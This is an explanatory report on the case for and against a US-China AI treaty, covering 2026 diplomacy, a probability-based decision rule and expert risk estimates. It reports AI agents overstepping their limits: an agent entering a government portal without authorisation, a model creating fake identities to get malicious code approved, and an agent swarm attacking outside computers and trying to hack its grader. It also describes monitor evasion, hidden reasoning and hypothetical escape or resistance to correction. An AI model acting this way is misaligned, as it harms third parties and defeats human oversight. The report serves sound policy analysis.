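# When to pursue an uncertain international AI treaty: the case for and against acting under high stakes

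## The proposals and the state of negotiations in December 2026

In an international AI treaty, states would accept limits on how they and the companies on their territory develop artificial intelligence. Most current proposals focus on the United States and China, the two leading powers in the field, and would temporarily slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. No such treaty exists as of early December 2026, but the two governments have promised to talk about the risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

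### The technology and the fear

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models with a program that processes vast amounts of text and practice tasks, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until its output scores well. Training requires computing power, or compute, which engineers often measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Compute matters to diplomats because it comes from chips and data centres, which a government can count or withhold. The US government already withholds some chips from China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier model.

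Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Misalignment is hard to rule out because developers train a model by rewarding its behavior, and they cannot yet reliably work out the reasons for that behavior from the billions of numbers that make up the model. A model with the intended goals can therefore look the same as one that has only learned what earns a good score, until they face a situation that training did not cover.

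People who fear a catastrophe usually also point to the automation of AI research. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress could outpace the people who test and control the results. A misaligned system more capable than its overseers might then hide what it was doing, copy itself elsewhere and resist correction. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic warned in September of a 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade. The analysts ABC interviewed disagreed about how likely an out-of-control AI is. Other dangers, such as AI-assisted terrorism, do not require misalignment.

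Two incidents in 2026 give the worry some support, on a much smaller scale. In June an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) describes both cases.

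A laboratory experiment bears on the common reply that people could simply switch off a dangerous system. Researchers from the University of Toronto and partner institutions built a prototype computer worm that uses an AI model to plan its attacks and runs that model on the machines it has infected. According to Clark in *Import AI 467*, the worm detected weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited about 53% of those, and copied itself after 88% of the successful exploits, so roughly 37% of full attacks worked. Anyone can download the model, and no company could cut it off. However, the researchers had set the worm its task and given it ready-made attack tools, so the experiment does not show whether a far more capable model would ever start such an attack unprompted.

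### What kind of agreement

The word "agreement" covers instruments of very different strength. In a dialogue, officials exchange views without taking on commitments. In a voluntary pledge, governments or companies state what they intend to do, and the main consequence of going back on it is embarrassment. A binding treaty creates obligations under international law, although no world police force enforces them and many treaties allow a party to withdraw after giving notice. Some treaties also provide for verification, which means methods, such as inspections, that parties use to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Verification allows a government to accept limits without relying on its rival's word.

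Proposals for AI also differ in how much they ask:

- An incident hotline lets governments warn each other when an AI system does something dangerous, and leaves development alone.
- A slowdown agreement lets frontier AI advance, but at a limited pace.
- A halt agreement stops the advance of frontier AI capabilities until set conditions are met.

An agreement's ambition and its legal strength vary independently. Two presidents could announce a halt in a joint press statement with no way to verify it, or set up a modest hotline through a fully ratified treaty. So far Washington and Beijing have agreed to the hotline, but only in summit texts that read more like a dialogue than a treaty.

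### From the July statement to the September summit

In July 2026 employees of the large Western AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that society may need the option to buy time, but that competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the means to slow the whole frontier at once. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Clark, who reprints the text, co-founded Anthropic and signed the statement.

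akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list made on 28 July, counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Clark later gave a total of about 1,337.

The statement's signatories asked for the tools to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They signed as individuals, which placed no obligation on their employers or on the government they addressed. Nearly half of them worked at one company. The list also does not show what people in Chinese laboratories think, and an international pace would mean little without those laboratories.

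The subject reached the front pages in September. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose name is on the July list, resigned and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and the heads of several companies called for tighter control of frontier development. At first, Trump dismissed the existential fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the race, while Chinese officials and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, ChinaTechNews reported.

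China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI during their latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi, who was in Washington that day on a state visit, said that AI development must always stay under human control. Trump expected no new guardrails from the summit. He wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is" and said that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

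The White House published the results late on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council followed a day later. The two texts run almost in parallel:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
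| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

The two governments' commitments differ only slightly in timing. Both promised to talk again and set up a channel, but neither promised to accept limits, inspections or penalties.

Even for the incident channel, Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, rejected the idea that the dialogue was a first step towards a treaty organisation, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

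The US and Chinese texts use different terms because Trump dislikes "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence", or SI, which in US government texts now means AI in general. The Chinese text kept "AI". The White House announced that both sides had agreed to the new term, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

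This difference in definition hardly matters in a dialogue, but it would in a treaty, because the parties must define what they are limiting. A ban on "super intelligence" in the White House sense would outlaw the entire AI industry, including the chatbot on a shop's website, while a ban in the researchers' sense would cover only systems that outperform people at nearly everything. From here on, this report uses "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense.

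### November 2026

The autumn's broadest pledge was the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves each of them to judge when the promise of testing applies. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, as The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

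A day later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington wanted its dialogue with Beijing to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The channel is narrower in purpose and lets each side alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

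Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of an Asia-Pacific summit. Three accounts differ on what they agreed about AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails, but conceded that they had not discussed what the minimum would be. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in a television interview on his return that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human taking part in the decision. In the Chinese readout, carried in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. The readout does not mention guardrails or military decisions.

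Only one side has described the understanding in public, which makes it hard to hold the other side to it. It is also unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. Neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate meeting of officials. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the talks as pending, with no public word on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

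Also in November, Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, but it probably makes it more respectable for Chinese officials to raise the danger, a change from the talk of fearmongering two months earlier.

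On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). He cannot impose that timetable. The United States takes nearly the opposite position. Trump had rejected global rules that might control or suppress the technology at the Shenzhen summit, and Washington has asked the G20, whose leaders it hosts this month, not to govern AI.

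### What makes the choice hard

None of the year's texts obliges a state or a company to slow down. It is hard to decide whether governments should now press for one that does, partly because nobody knows how great the danger is. Informed estimates of the chance of disaster range from negligible to 10% or more. Much depends on how soon AI can do original research, and the summer's evidence was mixed. In one experiment summarised by Clark, researchers gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both of its attempts because the experiments were poorly motivated and the work contributed nothing new. In the same newsletter, Clark reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science.

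Governments might also sign an agreement and then not keep it. Trump moved from leaving things as they were to favouring minimum guardrails in eight weeks, and could move back as fast. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that he told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That assurance is a poor basis for an agreement, since the danger may well outlast both men's time in office. Rivalry also gives governments a reason to break an agreement. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a government with that aim has a reason to evade any limit that would end its lead, and to suspect its rival of evading limits too.

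Even full compliance would not be enough if the agreement were badly designed. An agreement can limit the wrong thing, or bind careful developers while reckless ones continue in secret, and the July signatories themselves assumed that the tools for doing better do not yet exist. The incident channel is a small example of the problem. Neither text defines an incident, so both governments could keep their promise without ever sending a warning.

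## How to compare an uncertain agreement with having none

A government that is considering an AI agreement has to choose between two gambles. If it stays out, AI development may still go well. If it signs, the outcome depends partly on whether everyone keeps their word. Five quantities are enough to set out the comparison:

- R0 is the probability of catastrophe with no agreement.
- RH is the probability of catastrophe if an agreement holds, meaning that the parties sign it and broadly keep it while the danger lasts.
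- RF is the probability of catastrophe if an agreement fails, because the parties break it, evade it or abandon it too early.
- h is the probability that a signed agreement holds.
- c is the cost of the agreement itself, such as medicines that arrive later, expressed as an equivalent probability of catastrophe.

Catastrophe here means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control over AI. The cost c expresses the agreement's other downsides as an equivalent chance of catastrophe. If a government would accept at most an extra 1% chance of catastrophe to avoid those downsides, c is 1%.

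A signed agreement holds with probability h and fails with probability 1 − h. The total burden of signing is therefore h × RH + (1 − h) × RF + c, and signing is worthwhile when that sum is smaller than R0. Rearranging the terms gives the rule:

h(R0 − RH) > (1 − h)(RF − R0) + c

The left side is the danger a successful agreement removes, multiplied by the chance of success. The right side is the danger a failed agreement adds, multiplied by the chance of failure, plus the cost.

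Suppose R0 is 10%, RH is 4%, RF is 13% and c is zero. Success lowers the danger by 6 percentage points and failure raises it by 3, so signing is worthwhile when 6h > 3(1 − h), or when h is above one third. If c is 1%, h must be above about 44%.

A smaller danger can reverse the answer. Suppose R0 is 2%, RH 1.5%, RF 3% and c 0.5%, again only as an illustration. A government certain that the agreement will hold would then break even, because the half-point reduction in risk equals c. If it is any less certain, it should decline.

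### Which inputs drive the disagreement

Solving the rule for h gives the lowest acceptable chance of success, (RF − R0 + c) / (RF − RH). The table starts from the 10% example, with c at 1%, and changes one input at a time.

| Change | h must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| A failed agreement does no harm (RF 10%) | 17% |
| A successful agreement removes half as much danger (RH 7%) | 67% |
| A failed agreement adds three times as much danger (RF 19%) | 67% |
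| The cost triples (c 3%) | 67% |

In this example an error of two points in the cost matters as much as an error of six points in RF.

The exact size of R0 matters little among people who think the danger is large, even though it gets most of the public attention. Suppose that success always removes 60% of the danger and failure always adds 30%, as in the 10% illustration, and keep c at 1%. Someone who puts R0 at 50% then needs h to exceed 36%, and someone who puts it at 10% needs h to exceed 44%. Their estimates of the danger differ fivefold, but they should still come to similar views of the treaty. At an R0 of 2%, the threshold rises to 89%, because the cost would cancel most of the benefit of success.

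RF can also be lower than R0. A broken agreement might leave behind working inspection tools, or a few years of safety research that would not otherwise have happened. In that case, an agreement that requires little sacrifice is worth signing even if it will probably fail.

RH has to include whatever happens after the limits end, since a pause that nobody uses to make AI safer only postpones the danger. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a role-playing exercise in which the United States and China restricted computing power for AI development. They made little progress on alignment over several years, partly because few people could work with the systems. A new US administration then lifted the limits, development raced to superintelligence,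 and misaligned AI took over. By the definitions above that agreement failed, but only after years in which the limits did little to make AI safer.

Kokotajlo's estimates show how a pessimist would apply the rule. He thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions, and even under the slowdown he recommends, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. If R0 is 50%, RH is 15% and we ignore the cost, signing is worthwhile once h exceeds 59%, even if a failed agreement makes catastrophe certain. His 15% may already include the cases in which the agreement collapses. If so, it is the total risk after signing, and he can compare it directly with R0.

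### Signing an agreement and trying to get one

Negotiations may not produce an agreement for a government to sign. Let s be the chance that they do, and let V be the gain from signing it, which is the left side of the rule minus the right. Negotiating is then worth s times V, minus what the government gives up to do so.

In the 10% illustration, with c at 1% and h at 60%, V is 1.4 percentage points. Kokotajlo's group gives its proposal, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Using that range for s, an attempt would lower the expected danger by 0.07 to 0.28 points, and it would be worth making if the negotiations did less harm than that. A low s is therefore not enough reason to reject an attempt. If V is negative, the agreement would increase the danger, so a high s is a reason for alarm.

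Negotiating takes diplomats' time, and even calling for a pause can do damage, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If nobody heeds the call and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave the warning lose credibility. A campaign can also intensify competition by drawing attention to AI's strategic value. Bostrom adds that an unsuccessful campaign might bring more money into safety research as a milder alternative, which would offset some of these downsides or even outweigh them.

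The value of s is not fixed either. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposal for a halt agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord expects that to change because he thinks sceptics wrongly assume that the dangers will stay abstract. If progress is gradual, people near the threshold will be able to see the dangers in what existing systems can do. His argument is weaker if progress is sudden, because governments might then see the danger too late to negotiate.

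The terms of an agreement affect both s and h. In the short scenarios that Kokotajlo's group wrote about failed talks, the talks fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. If that is realistic, dropping inspections to get a signature would lower s as well as h.

### The argument that every alternative is worse

Advocates of these agreements often admit that their own proposals are dangerous. Scher and colleagues say theirs would forgo beneficial AI, create some openings for authoritarian rule, give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They still think it is worth pursuing because they consider racing towards superintelligence riskier. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A, its slowdown proposal in *AI 2040*, "The least bad plan we currently know of".

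The logic is sound. Surgeons perform operations on sick patients that would be indefensible on healthy ones. But the argument needs a complete list of the alternatives and evidence that the favoured measure is better than each of them.

Both groups discuss alternatives. Scher and colleagues mention licensing AI development, giving defenders early access to powerful systems, a joint global project, and racing ahead while slowing opponents down. Kokotajlo's group compares five plans. In Plan D, companies race as fast as they can. Plan C spends a few months of the American lead on safety, and Plan B does the same while sabotaging Chinese AI. Plan S shuts development down, and Plan A is the verified slowdown with China. Kokotajlo acknowledges that his group has not thought of every possible plan. The group published Plan A in early July 2026, and by the end of that month he had concluded that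 the United States should first regulate its own companies and then ask China to match it. He considers this both more plausible and a better strategy than the sequence in the scenario. A reader commenting on the group's announcement also noted that no scenario had the US government taking over the AI companies.

R0 should be the danger under the best policy available without an agreement. If domestic regulation alone could bring R0 in the 10% illustration down to 7%, then with the other figures unchanged and c at 1%, h would have to exceed 78% instead of 44%. Comparing a treaty only with an unrestrained race therefore makes the case for the treaty look stronger than it is.

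There is little evidence so far that Plan A would work better than the alternatives. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 role-playing exercises. Roughly ten began with the United States and China already agreed in principle on something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But the organisers assumed that the hardest diplomatic step had already been taken, and the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned. The exercises are useful for finding ways a plan could fail, such as the change of administration described earlier, but they cannot measure how often such failures would happen.

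In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, tells opponents to think hard about what they expect the government to do instead once a crisis is evident, and whether that would serve them better. This is partly fair, because refusing an agreement is also a policy, and its defenders should have to describe what they expect to follow from it. But the lack of a better plan doesn't make a treaty more reliable, and an opponent without one can still be right that a particular treaty would probably collapse and leave everyone worse off.

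### Rules for choosing without reliable probabilities

All of this assumes that someone can put numbers on h and the rest, and many people doubt it. Statisticians, economists and lawyers have proposed several rules for such cases. The 10% illustration, with c at 1%, gives these totals:

| | If the agreement would hold | If the agreement would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 5% | 14% |
| Do not sign | 10% | 10% |

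Under maximin, which Abraham Wald developed for statistics in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), a government compares only the worst result of each option and picks the least bad. The worst result of signing is a 14% chance of extinction and the worst result of not signing is a 10% chance, so the government should not sign, even if it is 99% sure that the agreement would hold. If it compares final outcomes instead of probabilities, maximin ranks the two options equally, because extinction is the worst outcome of both.

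Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Regret is the gap between the result a government gets and the best it could have had in the same circumstances. Here, its regret is 5 points if it stays out of an agreement that would have held, and 4 if it signs one that fails. Signing has the smaller maximum regret, so Savage's rule gives the opposite answer to Wald's on the same figures. With only these two options and two possible outcomes, minimax regret amounts to treating h as 50%, and there may be no evidence for that figure. Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that the rule has another weakness, which is that adding an option can reverse the ranking of the original two. This matters here because the list of alternatives keeps growing.

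Worst-case reasoning works better on a single unknown for which there is some evidence. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies it to the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. In Gan's model, a regulator promises that the monthly chance of catastrophe from a frontier AI company will stay under a ceiling, and that none of the company's advances in capability will arrive more than 12 months late, since a longer delay might let a rival catch up. Both promises must hold at every level of productivity that the regulator cannot rule out.

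Meeting the ceiling requires safety research to cut the final model's danger by a factor of about 57, or 5.8 halvings. In Gan's main scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. It can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

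Gan then constructs a policy that needs at most 21% more productivity than this minimum. The company does safety research first and then follows its original development path, which by then takes a smaller share of its computing power because the total has grown. At the lowest productivity at which this policy works, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services and the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario.

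The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. Because Gan assumes that the company obeys the rule, the results bear on RH and c but not on h or RF. Gan also declines to convert lost services into an equivalent risk, which c requires. Still, the model shows that no policy can guarantee both promises if safety research might achieve nothing. Worst-case reasoning therefore needs evidence that the research achieves something to be useful, which makes such evidence valuable to a negotiator.

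Diplomats are more familiar with the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Scher and colleagues reason similarly when they call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, because inaction and regulation both carry risks. In the case of an AI treaty, precaution counts against both building superintelligence and creating a worldwide enforcement system that might become oppressive. Sunstein did defend a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments also weigh the costs of preventing them, which means considering RF and c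 again.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman showed that the worst losses can dominate a cost-benefit analysis if their probability falls slowly as they get larger, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. Under some assumptions the expected loss is infinite. William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only in special conditions. The rule used here caps the loss at catastrophe, so the expected loss is always finite, but unlikely and severe possibilities should still count in the estimates. An official who thinks there is an 80% chance that the true danger is 1%, and a 20% chance that it is 46%, should enter the average of 10%, even though 1% is more likely. Likewise, a small chance that a failed treaty leads to war could raise the average for RF a good deal.

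Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that keeping a choice open has value. Suppose that building superintelligence now has an even chance of gaining or losing 100 units, so its expected value is zero. A government that could wait and learn the outcome in advance would build only in the good case, so waiting would be worth 50 units before subtracting any losses from the delay. This favours an agreement because a pause, unlike extinction, is reversible. The value of waiting comes entirely from what people learn in the meantime, so it shrinks if they learn little. It also shrinks if the pause becomes hard to reverse, and Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced worldwide ban could become permanent. Any deaths during the delay are irreversible too.

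### Tiny probabilities

Philosophers have a standard objection to arguments that multiply small chances by enormous stakes. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely you think he is to pay, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. If governments made policy this way, anyone could change it by telling a frightening enough story. Policy could also keep reversing, because somebody can always imagine a tiny chance that the treaty itself ends the world.

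Bostrom had written that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström takes extinction from AI very seriously, but he was extremely uneasy at the thought of politicians using this claim to guide policy. He recalls in *Full speed ahead!* that he raised this worry in a 2016 book.

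The usual reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and note that governments already impose strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely.

That reply covers R0, but a government also needs to know how much difference its own action makes. In the example above, a negotiation attempt with a 5% chance of success lowered the danger by 0.07 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,400. That reduction is small, but it is within the range of risks that Scher and colleagues say governments already guard against, and it is about 70,000 times the reduction in Bostrom's example. The objection is stronger against a single campaigner, whose effect on the outcome could be thousands of times smaller, and against anyone who cannot say whether V is positive.

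### The cost of delay to people now alive

Bostrom argues that delaying superintelligence by some years would do more harm than most treaty advocates think, because of the people who would die in the meantime. Some 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a well-aligned superintelligence might cure. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

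He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have on average about 40 years left to live. If it went well and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. That limit is so high almost entirely because success is assumed to cure ageing. If success only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

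The choice becomes more realistic when people can wait for safety research to reduce the risk. These are some of the best waiting times from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with no discount for benefits that come later:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
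| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is worthwhile only while the risk falls fast enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime. The results are also sensitive to other assumptions. If people value benefits 3% less for each year they have to wait, the 8-month wait becomes 2.6 years. The same discount changes the best choice from launching now to never launching when the starting risk is 50% and there is no safety progress.

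Bostrom overstates the harm of short delays by treating 40 years of remaining life as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. If the risk falls by 10% a year, his formula puts the best time to launch at the point when the risk has dropped to about 19%. With a death rate of 0.8%, the risk would have to drop to about 6%, so a starting risk of 20% would justify waiting roughly a decade instead of eight months. The corrected figures are rough because the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but the difference is large.

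Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once developers can study a system capable of superintelligence. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This counts against an immediate, long halt but is compatible with a limited agreement like the one he suggests. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems came within reach, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

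Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and much of what living people want besides longer lives. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. In a LessWrong discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader said that the choice of ethical framework settles the answer in advance. Another complained that Bostrom treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side case, when it might save many of the same lives. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it could form part of a more plausible view.

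The dispute is largely about the size of c. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive immediately and cure ageing, each year of delay would deprive about 0.8% of people now alive of their chance at a very long life. On Bostrom's view, that is roughly as bad as a 0.8% chance of killing everyone. For a ten-year halt, c would then be about 8%, more than the 6 points that a successful agreement saves in the 10% illustration. For a one-year pause, c would be less than one point. Anyone who also counts the people who could live in later centuries will get a far smaller c, because extinction would also prevent those lives, while a ten-year delay would hardly affect them.

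## What is likely to happen without a treaty

Estimating R0, the danger without an agreement, requires forecasting how capable and how misaligned future AI systems will be, and what governments and companies will do in place of a treaty. Tests of current models help a little with this estimate, mainly by showing what has kept people safe so far.

### The danger from current systems

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined the claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic is right, but mainly because the models are not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far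 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

If models are safe because they are weak, each gain in capability makes them less safe unless safeguards improve to compensate. One of the main safeguards, reading the reasoning that many models write out before they act for signs of a bad plan, is becoming less effective. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes,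 which are closed test environments, while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models evaded the monitor more often, though the test did not measure whether they would try to escape without being told to.

An accident this summer provides better evidence about inclination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but far short of the catastrophe that R0 measures.

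### What experts estimate

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from autumn 2023, before most of this evidence existed. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They tried three wordings of the question about catastrophe:

| What is the probability that... | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
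| future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control advanced AI causes it? | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the answer to the second question should not be higher than the answer to the first. It was twice as high, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

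Professional forecasters are much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on short-range questions, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of argument barely changed either group's views. The organisers defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, which excludes a future, included in R0, where billions of people survive under AI systems they cannot control. The superforecasters also underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which they had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. That error doesn't prove that they are wrong about extinction, but it is a reason not to rely on their figure alone.

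Some of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. When Severin Field surveyed 111 AI professionals for a 2025 paper on why experts disagree about existential risk, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Individual estimates are also hard to compare because they may cover different outcomes. Amodei said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides extinction.

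The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. Forecasters can usually count similar past events or use a tested model, and neither exists for extinction by AI. They are right that the figures are opinions, but a government that ignores them still has to act on some view of the danger. With the figures, it can at least see which opinions most affect its estimate. Suppose an official gives 50% of her weight to the superforecasters' 0.4%, 40% to the surveyed researchers' 5%, and 10% to a pessimist like Kokotajlo at 50%. Her R0 is about 7%, and 5 of those points come from the pessimist, so her most important question is how much weight pessimists deserve.

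### The case that the danger is overstated

Narayanan and Kapoor would concede little to the pessimists. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. It distinguishes between better AI methods, useful products built on them, and the adoption of those products. Adoption happens only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm, as in hospitals, which gives people time to notice problems.

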